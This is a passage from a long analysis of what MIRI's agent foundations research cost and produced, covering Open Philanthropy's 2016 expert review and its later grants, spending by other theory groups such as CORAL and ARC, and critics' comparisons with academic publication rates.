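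In 2017, MIRI told donors that, to a first approximation, its ability to use more money well would grow in proportion to the researchers it added. MIRI did hire many more researchers, but the number of published results did not grow with them. On the middle estimate, the $5.8 million spent on agent foundations through 2017 produced six named results, and the $10.7 million spent from 2018 to 2024 produced four. This doesn't disprove MIRI's claim, which was about useful work, and much of the later work was private. But anyone who had used the record through 2017 to predict how much published theory a donation would fund would have been far too optimistic.

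MIRI also spent some of the extra money on raises in 2018 for staff who had been earning well below market rates. The raises may have kept good researchers from leaving, but they added no new ones and made the same work more expensive. In its 2017 appeal, MIRI had suggested that because its reserves were so much stronger, that year might be a better one than usual for long-time supporters to fund other projects.

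A donor could also fund a researcher instead of an organization. *2017 AI risk literature review and charity* gives the example of someone impressed by logical induction, who could fund Garrabrant directly and ignore MIRI. The review favors judging organizations, partly because this holds them accountable. It compares each group's output with its budget to get an average, then considers what might make the next donation more or less effective. For MIRI, that adjustment now matters more than the average, because the agent foundations team is gone and the past cost of its theorems is a poor guide to what a new donation would buy.

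## How did funders who examined the work judge the return?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned expert reviews of MIRI's work on agent foundations and concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year. By 2020 it had given about $14 million more. A very positive review of logical induction contributed to the first increase, although Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of the research as a whole. About 70% of its total funding for MIRI came in two later grants, for which it published no new assessment of MIRI's results.

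### The 2016 review

The larger grant would have run for two years and let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI especially hard to evaluate, because MIRI worked outside academia on unusual problems and few people clearly had the background to judge its research. Nick Beckstead led the investigation with Daniel Dewey, a program officer for AI risk. MIRI sent them what it considered its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months: three finished papers, an unfinished draft and an unpublished result.

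The selection favored work by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had requested. This made it a better guide to what another hire would contribute, and so to the marginal return on a grant. It also left out older work that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, might have helped write.

The four advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the papers and the draft. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the unpublished result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential at the time. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The advisors and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare their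 impressions.

### What the reviewers found

Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more in that time.

The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that reasons about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, but thought Fallenstein and Kumar had needed less than a year of combined work.

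Reviewers disagreed about the difficulty of another paper, on making predictions when the correct answers arrive late. One thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write up a correct proof. Because these estimates differ so much, the figure of one to three years can only be rough.

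The advisors also judged usefulness separately from technical difficulty. One called Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because the advisor expected AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb. Another thought it about as promising as other AI safety proposals. The advisors strongly agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Today's most capable AI systems use deep learning, so events have so far moved toward that scenario.

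The student comparison implies a rough cost. MIRI spent about $2.5 million in 2015 and the first half of 2016, when it had about seven researcher-years of staff time. Soares counted ten papers directly related to MIRI's agendas from January 2015 to March 2016. If the five reviewed items took half of MIRI's money and staff time, they cost

$2.5 million ÷ 2 ≈ $1.3 million,

or about 3.5 researcher-years. Dividing by one to three student-years gives $0.4 million to $1.3 million for each year of student-level output. That looks expensive, even though the total includes overhead and workshops. But it prices only technical output, and MIRI disputed that this was the right thing to measure.

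### What MIRI had predicted

Before the outside reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict their results. Soares (2016) published the predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The table compares the probabilities Soares gave for the outside reviewers' opinions with what happened.

| Work reviewed | Good | Middling | Bad | Reception |
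|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | One outside review, favorable |
| Unfinished draft by Kosoy | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Paper on probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two outside reviews, neither impressed |
| Paper on delayed answers | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two outside reviews, both critical |

Soares was broadly right that the work would get a cool reception, but he gave the paper that reviewers liked best only a 10% chance of a good review. He also expected no serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found gaps in the main proof of the paper on delayed answers. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

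MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked time to discuss the work enough with its researchers. If so, the unenthusiastic reviews were weak evidence that it had made little progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers. A critic of MIRI found MIRI's defense worrying. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the subject. The critic argued that if MIRI could not convince Dewey, it had little hope of persuading AI researchers in general.

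The choice of papers may also have hurt MIRI. The papers on mathematical statements and delayed answers represented the two lines of work that led to logical induction, but Soares thought neither was very interesting alone. To test technical impressiveness, Soares would have considered replacing them with Critch's paper on limited proof searches and the one on the grain of truth problem. MIRI had offered the grain of truth paper, and Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but it did not meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria.

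### Is framing a problem an output?

Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had argued that difficult proofs were the wrong thing to look for. An early proposal for making an AI indifferent to its off switch had failed, but researchers who knew about it could see that the problem was open and what a solution had to do. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating such problems clearly. He thought the useful core of a solution would probably be simple enough that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

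A researcher who donated to MIRI that winter made a similar objection to the student comparison, calling it "bemusingly unfair". The donor argued that putting a problem in technical form can be important work even if the solution is then easy, and thought it was easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the groundwork for a new one. The donor found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, and thought Open Philanthropy's wording implied a much lower standard.

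One of the advisors replied that the reviewers did care about building theories. For example, an outside reviewer had questioned how well MIRI had framed the problem, asking why the properties it chose for assigning probabilities were the right ones and whether they would help anyone who had to make a decision in limited time. The donor accepted that the review had been significantly concerned with this framing. By the end, they disagreed mainly over how to interpret MIRI's unclear explanations. The donor gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that research MIRI could not explain the value of might have little value.

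Reviewers also criticized MIRI's algorithms for being extremely slow. Soares replied that MIRI was not trying to produce practical methods, and that even a very slow algorithm was progress because existing theories of ideal reasoning described procedures no computer could carry out. Soares attributed most of the disagreement about priorities to two beliefs. Compared with the advisors, Soares thought it would be harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and easier for basic research to influence which kind of AI came first. Both beliefs affect how valuable a result is, rather than how much MIRI had produced for its money.

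### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It was not confident that it fully understood the research, and it noted that Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. It also thought a grant could be very valuable if the work was better than it looked, because traditional funders were unlikely to support it.

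Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI would draw more technical people into AI safety and add to the variety of approaches. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work explaining the danger that an AI might pursue the wrong goals. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's limited contact with academic researchers and its undiplomatic communication.

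The grant to MIRI was similar in size to what Open Philanthropy expected to give its stronger academic grantees in AI safety, but Open Philanthropy warned readers not to infer that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It expected to renew the grant the next year. After two years, it would probably want to see a stronger case for the research, impressive machine learning results or some other new benefit.

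### What changed in 2017

In 2017 Dewey published a more detailed assessment of the kind of research that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help researchers build safe AI if they did little other safety research. Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10% after accounting for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Dewey found no case where a complete theory of this type had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system.

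Even a 10% chance was enough for Dewey to want to fund some of the research, because few others would. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep testing whether its theories applied to advanced AI, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Dewey was more positive about MIRI's decision theory, which a few philosophers considered a major advance in their field.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page for that grant, the increase in support was largely due to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors, and the machine learning community in general, considered this researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified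 who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

After weighing its advisors' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of the research, but it was now more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It would not normally have made such a grant to a laboratory because of one review, but it also gave weight to MIRI's history and distinctive views. An academic critic objected to its relying on a single review for this grant. Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

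Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described the $1.25 million a year as half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy had made its increased support conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. It usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, so that the organization would not depend too heavily on one donor.

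### The grants of 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI are listed below.

| Award date | Amount | Length | Per year | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50M | Uncertainty about the review, past influence, variety of approaches |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25M | New review of logical induction, less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
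| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33M | Committee members' averaged votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85M | Committee members' averaged votes |

The total is $14.76 million, including a separate $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety. The last two grants make up $10.36 million of this.

Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, shows that the grant supplemented one from 2017 and that Open Philanthropy added to it in November 2019. MIRI planned to use the money for alignment research, a summer fellowship, workshops and internships. For both the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy explained only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount.

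Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of staff and trusted outside advisors who read material from several organizations, discussed them, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. It adopted this method partly because it did not understand each organization well enough to provide the oversight it wanted. It also warned that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

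MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. This was more than the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017. MIRI also received $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what it had expected, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

The original announcement credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019) explained in a later update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Open Philanthropy had dropped the plan after legal charges against Delo. It never received Delo's money, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid the whole grant. However, the 2020 *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page of their foundation, Good Ventures, lists $6,243,750,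 which is the full grant minus the amount planned from Delo.

Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two grantmaking teams. In 2025, the MIRI grants it listed alongside its 2017 and 2019 awards included none made after 2020. Moskovitz's 2026 gift came after the agent foundations team had left, so it was not a judgment on the theory.

### What the grants show about value for money

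The size of Open Philanthropy's grants is a poor measure of what it thought MIRI's results were worth. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records a July 2017 recommendation of $2.4 million over four years for safety research at that academic group. That was $600,000 a year, less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI three months later, while still skeptical of MIRI's research. The larger grant to MIRI could reflect its budget, its early influence or its need for money as easily as a higher return.

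A grant that covers half of a budget also depends on costs. If MIRI had needed twice as much money to prove the same theorems, half of its budget would have doubled too. The committee's members did at least compare organizations when they voted, because they were dividing one budget among several. But those organizations belonged to the effective altruism movement, so the votes cannot show whether MIRI got more from its money than a university theory group would have.

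Most of the money probably did not pay for agent foundations. Suppose MIRI divided Open Philanthropy's general grants among its activities in the same way as the rest of its spending. Using the middle estimates of the agent foundations share (about 50% for the first grant, 28% for the second and 25% for the last two), the field received, in millions of dollars,

(0.50 × 50%) + (3.75 × 28%) + (10.36 × 25%) ≈ 3.9.

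That is about a quarter of the $14.76 million total, so treating the whole sum as an endorsement of agent foundations would overstate Open Philanthropy's support for it nearly fourfold. By 2020 Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI about twice as much each year as MIRI had spent in all of 2017, when Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size for this research.

A funder can also expect a good return from research whose results have so far been disappointing. Dewey's 10% chance would justify a grant if success were valuable enough, even if most of the papers had no effect. The choice also depends on what else the money could do. Dewey observed that MIRI could expand if it had more money, while funding other technical safety work often took a lot of staff time. The donor who defended MIRI in 2016 similarly said that other groups were mainly short of researchers. The donor guessed that this favored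 MIRI by a factor of five to 20 for someone giving money instead of labor, but was very unsure of the number.

The reviews are better evidence about output than the grants are, and they suggest that most of the sampled papers were modest results for the money. They provide much less evidence about logical induction, which no outside expert reviewed in 2016 and which changed Open Philanthropy's view in 2017. A donor who gives the most weight to the typical paper has reason to agree with the 2016 assessment, while one who thinks a single exceptional result can justify the spending on many ordinary ones has more reason to agree with the 2017 decision. Neither assessment covers the theory that MIRI produced after 2017, on which it spent most of its agent foundations money.

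## What do other agent foundations groups spend and produce?

Nonprofits and independent researchers outside MIRI now spend roughly $5 million a year on agent foundations and closely related theory, supporting about 23 people. Most of these groups do not publish what they spend, so the total could be as low as $2.3 million or as high as $9 million. Including neighboring kinds of theory raises the estimate to about $19 million.

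### The main public record of grants

The best list of payments comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn to make. In 2025 it asked twelve evaluators to estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn then decided how far to defer to each evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.3 million, including these grants for agent foundations:

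| Recipient | Amount | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Theory of concepts |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Natural abstractions |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | $244,000 | Training and research |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | Natural abstractions |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Agents that trust their successors |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 | Learning theory for agents |
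| Total | $1,667,000 | |

That is 4.9% of the round. The evaluators included Bourgon and Soares, although MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their own agent foundations team a year earlier. Their six-person panel recommended $634,000 of the $1.67 million, which was about 4% of the panel's total recommendations. The fund published only the panel's combined figures, so outsiders can't tell what either of them thought of these applicants.

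These amounts are a rough guide to yearly spending, because a recipient may spend a grant over two years or have other donors. The fund also warned that some recommendations might never become grants. It named MIRI as the charity receiving half of the money for Sam Eisenstat's program, so some agent foundations money may still pass through MIRI's accounts even though the team has left.

### CORAL

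CORAL has the clearest figures. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application, Vanessa Kosoy put the group's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. The team consisted of Kosoy and Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism, so a researcher-year cost about $200,000, compared with about $340,000 for MIRI's agent foundations work on the middle estimate.

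CORAL's money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor lottery, MIRI, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research. Adding CORAL's spending to MIRI's counts MIRI's contribution twice.

The application was for money to hire a third researcher, and it raised nothing. But the funding for CORAL's existing work is relatively secure. ALTER (2026), the Israeli nonprofit that employs Kosoy, reported that ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Open Philanthropy were funding it until about the end of 2027.

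Kosoy's paper "Ambiguous Online Learning" is an example of the research this money funds. In ordinary online learning, a program predicts one label at a time and then sees the right answer. Kosoy lets the program predict several labels at once, for cases where the true rule allows more than one outcome. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and excludes every label the true rule doesn't allow, so the program can't succeed by naming every label.

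Kosoy proved that only three levels of difficulty are possible. For any set of candidate rules, the number of mistakes that the best learner must risk over N rounds stays roughly constant, grows like √N, or grows like N. Over a million rounds, that means a fixed number of mistakes, about a thousand, or about a million, ignoring logarithmic factors. A designer who knows which case applies can tell whether learning is feasible. The theorem does not establish whether the rules that matter for AI safety fall into an easy case.

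The paper appears in the 2026 *Conference Program* of the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue in its field. In 2025, the same conference accepted a paper by Appel and Kosoy on decision-making with infra-Bayesian hypotheses, according to papers.cool, which indexes conference papers. If CORAL spends $400,000 every year, it spends about that much per conference paper, although two papers are a very small sample. On the middle estimate, MIRI paid $1.27 million for each journal or conference paper.

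The 2026 paper lists Kosoy's affiliation as the Technion, an Israeli university. ALTER (2024) explained that ARIA's contract is with Ashgro, a charity that handles money for research projects, and that Ashgro pays ALTER, which pays Kosoy. Dividing fractional credit by affiliation would therefore assign the whole paper to the Technion, which may not have paid for any of it.

### Natural abstractions

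Wentworth and Lorell together received $488,000 from the 2025 round. They study whether two minds that learn about the same world must form concepts that translate into each other's terms. If so, people might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and check its goals.

Their central result has a short proof in its simplest form. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about many flips of a bent coin but explain the flips with different hidden quantities. Alice uses the coin's bias, which she can work out from either the first half of the flips or the second. Bob uses some other quantity that accounts for everything the two halves have in common. Once he knows it, the first half tells him nothing more about the second. Bob's quantity must then determine Alice's:

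1. Alice can calculate her quantity from the first half alone, and also from the second half alone.
2. Given Bob's quantity, the two halves are independent. Alice's quantity depends only on the first half and also only on the second, so it must be independent of itself.
3. Only something with a fixed value is independent of itself, so Bob's quantity fixes the value of Alice's.

Nobody can work out a coin's exact bias from a finite number of flips, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions that allow small errors. The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to relax. In a 2024 post, "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures", they showed that two sets of predictions can be almost identical even though one has a quantity like Alice's and the other has nothing close to it. Two real systems will never agree exactly, so this is a serious gap between the theorem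 and its intended use.

A cost per output is hard to calculate here. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, lists ten outputs on natural abstractions, but several are by people other than Wentworth and Lorell, including Scott Garrabrant and a group of machine learning researchers. Dividing the $488,000 by ten would count work that the pair's donors did not fund.

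### Researchers who left MIRI

Abram Demski lost his job when MIRI closed its team in 2024. In *Understanding Trust project update*, from early 2026, he reported that grants and donations had covered his work for 2025 and 2026, and he invited funding for 2027. He did not give the amounts.

The funding for 2025 supported two papers on how an agent can trust a future version of itself, although Demski had drafted one in 2024. The earlier paper treats self-modification as a special action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the later paper, any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, and the agent can only estimate the chance that it will. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its computer by walking off a ledge as well as by editing its code. Demski calls the later paper an incremental improvement. He also mentored four people, two of whom became co-authors, and wrote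 a post every day in November.

Demski says most of his hope for the research now comes from Eisenstat's "Condensation", a theory of concepts. Eisenstat had also worked at MIRI, and his program received the largest of the 2025 grants in the table. Both continued their research after MIRI's decision ended their jobs.

### Dovetail, Orthogonal and AFFINE

Neither Dovetail nor Orthogonal publishes a budget. Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, works on the "agent structure problem", the question of whether any system that reliably achieves goals in many environments must contain something like a model of the world and a search for good plans. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated its staff at two and found $60,000 in announced funding for 2023 and 2024, from the Long-Term Future Fund. Even if that money covered only one year, it comes to $30,000 per person, so the group probably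 had other income or very low pay. The survey described Dovetail's 2024 output as mostly exposition. In 2025 the group ran a fellowship and published a report on it.

Orthogonal set out to define mathematically a goal that would be safe to give a very powerful AI. There is little public information about its finances. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a $55,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in July 2023.

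Two members of Orthogonal have since joined the core team of AFFINE, according to *AFFINE event prep*, a page on the crowdfunding site Manifund. AFFINE mainly tries to produce researchers. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, also on Manifund, it told donors that it needed at least $179,520 to prepare and run a month-long seminar in 2026. That minimum is nearly the cost of a researcher-year at CORAL. AFFINE hoped to follow the seminar with a fellowship for about ten people. Whether the seminar was worth the money depends on what its participants do over the next several years. AFFINE wrote in its retrospective that the field had not yet managed to state its core problems satisfactorily, so it does not expect quick theorems.

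### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is probably the largest of these groups, but its work only partly fits the definition of agent foundations. ARC wants a mathematical theory of how to explain a neural network's behavior. Like logical induction, this theory concerns reasonable estimates about a computation that nobody can fully carry out. But ARC studies systems trained by machine learning, and its theory doesn't have to involve agents.

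The usual way to predict how often a network will do something is to run it many times. This works badly for rare events. If a network behaves dangerously on one input in a million, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes

1 ÷ (0.1² × 0.000001) = 100 million runs.

ARC wants to calculate such rates from the network's structure. According to 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that such a method, given enough advice about the structure, can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC has revised the conjecture several times and has not proved it.

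Paul Christiano, the most optimistic of the advisors who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy in 2016, returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He also expected that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is an earlier test than donors to agent foundations have usually had.

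The post contains no budget. The 2024 survey found $1.7 million in announced funding for ARC's theory work in 2023 and 2024, and estimated its staff at one to ten people.

ARC also provides the clearest evidence that AI models are doing part of this research. Christiano wrote that models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work and that its researchers already rely on them extensively. ARC is hiring an engineer to build better tools and secure access to models and computing power, with the aim of "automating ourselves as quickly as possible". Christiano did not say what the models cost or how much of the work they do. If models do a larger share of the work, counting researcher-years will miss more of the effort, and computing will make up more of the total cost.

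### British public money

The UK government is now a possible source of much larger sums. AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project and £12 million in new funding, which brought the total to £27 million. The money comes from a coalition including ARIA, AI companies and other governments. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, individual awards can reach £1 million, but AISI was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

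The project funds many kinds of alignment research, and AISI's announcement does not give a figure for agent foundations. Even a small share would matter in such a small field. One percent of the £27 million, or £270,000, would pay for most of a year at CORAL. A tenth, spread over two years, would add about £1.35 million (roughly $1.8 million) a year. The estimate below leaves out the project's funding, apart from CORAL's, because much of it may go to universities.

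### A rough total

The table gives yearly spending in millions of dollars, with the number of full-time people in parentheses.

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 0.40 (2) | 0.40 (2) | 0.60 (3) |
| Other recipients of the 2025 grants | 0.76 (5) | 1.53 (8) | 2.29 (12) |
| Demski, Dovetail and other independents | 0.30 (4) | 1.05 (7) | 2.80 (14) |
| ARC | 0.85 (5) | 2.04 (6) | 3.40 (10) |
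| Total | 2.3 (16) | 5.0 (23) | 9.1 (39) |

For the other 2025 grant recipients, the middle estimate assumes that they spend the grant in one year and have no other income. The low estimate spreads the grant over two years, and the high estimate adds another 50% from other donors. The staff numbers for these recipients are guesses, since the grants to AFFINE and Eisenstat's program may each support several people.

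Independent researchers are the least certain part of the estimate. The 2025 survey lists eight people under agent foundations, or seven without Eisenstat, who is already in the table. The middle estimate assumes all seven work full time and cost $150,000 each, which is well above Dovetail's announced funding per person but well below the individual grants to Wentworth, Lorell and Payor. The low estimate assumes four people at $75,000 each, and the high estimate assumes 14 at $200,000 each.

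For ARC, the low estimate is half of the $1.7 million announced for two years. The middle and high estimates assume six and ten people, respectively, at MIRI's full cost of $340,000 per researcher-year. Without ARC, the middle total is $3.0 million and 17 people.

The survey's staff estimates allow a partial check. Its online table, Shallow Review, has no staff figure for agent foundations itself, but its figures for the learning-theoretic agenda (CORAL's program), natural abstractions, agents that trust their successors, and ARC's kind of theory add up to between 6 and 33 people. The middle estimate without the seven independents is 16, which falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to fit many other estimates.

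If the middle estimate is right, the other groups now spend nearly twice as much on agent foundations, even without ARC, as MIRI did from 2019 to 2022 (about $1.6 million a year by the same kind of estimate). The field therefore did not shrink to almost nothing when MIRI gave it up. The other groups also seem to spend less per person, partly because many of their researchers work alone or in pairs and need little management. But some of that difference comes from the assumed $150,000, so it is weak evidence that they are more efficient.

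### Drawing the boundary wider

Researchers in several neighboring fields ask similar questions with different tools. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that relates what a neural network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. The nonprofit Timaeus uses it to study how networks change during training. Researchers who work on causal abstraction test whether a network implements a simpler cause-and-effect model that people can understand. Theorists of multi-agent AI study cooperation and conflict, sometimes with causal diagrams that represent each agent's choices, information and goals.

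The next table adds these fields one at a time. The survey gives most staff numbers as wide ranges, so the table uses the geometric mean of each range, which is about 3 for a range of 1 to 10 and about 22 for a range of 10 to 50. The cost figures use an assumed $218,000 per person, the average in the middle estimate above. The output counts come from the survey and include forum posts.

| Fields included | People | Spending | Outputs listed for 2025 | Cost per output |
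|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and ARC | 23 | $5.0M | 35 | $143,000 |
| Plus corrigibility and other alignment theory | 39 | $8.5M | 65 | $131,000 |
| Plus singular learning theory and related work | 61 | $13.3M | 79 | $168,000 |
| Plus causal abstraction | 78 | $17.0M | 82 | $207,000 |
| Plus multi-agent theory | 88 | $19.2M | 94 | $204,000 |

The widest boundary nearly quadruples the spending but raises the cost per output by less than half. Anyone arguing that the field is neglected therefore has a strong reason to draw the boundary narrowly, while the choice matters less for estimating productivity. The staff numbers are very uncertain. At the extremes of the ranges, the widest boundary could include anywhere from 54 to 169 people, and some of them work for universities or Google DeepMind, where costs may be quite different.

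The listed outputs are also a selection. At least three of the ten under agent foundations are by Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student, and his co-authors, including one that continues MIRI's 2016 work on the grain of truth problem. A university probably paid for much of that research, so the nonprofits' true cost per output is higher than the table suggests. The counts also can't be used to measure growth over time. Shallow Review includes about 800 links for 2025, up from about 300 for 2024, but its compilers say the increase reflects a more thorough search as well as a larger field. They also stopped collecting funding figures, which makes the 2024 amounts for Dovetail and ARC harder to update.

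The effect is smaller in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants. The fund recommended a total of $1.64 million for four neighboring groups: Timaeus, the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group called Live Theory, and PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships. Including them would nearly double the $1.67 million for agent foundations. But 79% of the neighboring groups' money depended on their raising matching donations, while none of the money for agent foundations did.

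## How does the record compare with academic theory groups?

Academic mathematicians and computer scientists publish more often than MIRI's agent foundations researchers did, and their papers cost less, even when the cost includes the salaries and buildings that universities pay for. From 2013 to 2017, MIRI published about 0.7 journal or conference papers per researcher-year, while mathematicians at Norwegian universities averaged 1.9 publications a year. The gap is much smaller in branches of pure mathematics where researchers publish less often. MIRI's critics and defenders have argued since 2014 about whether papers are a fair measure.

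### The 2014 argument

When su3su2u1 counted MIRI's six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations, the comparison with a graduate student was fairly specific. Most physics students who finish a doctorate, su3su2u1 wrote, publish that many papers individually in about half the time. MIRI was then about 14 years old, so half the time is seven years. The standard is modest if "that many" means the six papers and demanding if it includes the presentations:

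6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.9 a year

19 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.7 a year.

Scott Alexander, who recorded the argument on Slate Star Codex, understood su3su2u1 to expect a couple of solid publications a year from one good student. By that standard, MIRI produced about a tenth of what it should have.

MIRI's defenders replied that it had only just turned to mathematics. They said much of its earlier research was about strategy, such as how soon to expect advanced AI, and that hardly any journals covered the subject. A MIRI employee added that the institute was short of staff and would have liked a full-time science writer to turn its results into papers.

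This did not persuade su3su2u1, who remembered talks from well before 2013 in which the institute described Friendly AI research as its main purpose. The critic acknowledged that a new director seemed to be fixing things and that MIRI might later deserve a better assessment, but thought donors should judge it by its past.

The later record partly supports the defenders, because MIRI's output rose after it turned to mathematics. It had averaged 1.4 papers and presentations a year (19 in 14 years). From 2013 to 2017, it listed 12 journal and conference papers on agent foundations alone, or 2.4 a year. But it was also spending more by then, and it listed only one more such paper after 2017.

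### The 2018 argument

The second dispute followed Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant to MIRI. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a philosopher of science noted that the grant was more than double a European Research Council starting grant, which is about €1.5 million and among the most prestigious in the European Union. The paper on logical induction had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and the philosopher found no journal articles by MIRI since 2015. MIRI did not answer the philosopher's questions, and Open Philanthropy said it did not have permission to share its reviewer's reasoning. The philosopher argued that a panel of experts should choose among competing proposals, with publication record as an important criterion.

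The two grants are hard to compare as totals because they cover different periods. An ERC starting grant can last five years, which makes it about €300,000 a year. MIRI received more than three times as much, $1.25 million a year for three years. But an ERC grant supports one investigator's team, and MIRI had 11 research staff at the end of 2017. MIRI's grant came to about $114,000 a year for each of them, roughly the amount per person that an ERC grant would provide for a team of three. Open Philanthropy was paying only about half of MIRI's budget, so the full cost per person was about twice as high.

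A commenter who had donated to MIRI and benefited from Open Philanthropy's funding defended MIRI's record. The commenter noted that computer scientists often value conference papers more than journal articles, and that a shorter version of the logical induction paper had appeared at a respectable conference. The commenter also used a very broad comparison with groups such as Norwegian computer scientists to estimate a normal rate of about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year, which MIRI's peer-reviewed technical work seemed to match.

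The philosopher thought a few papers in two or three years was still a poor return, and said that groups with far smaller grants published more. The philosopher asked only that MIRI publish some papers in high-impact journals, not that it publish as much as possible.

### How often academics publish

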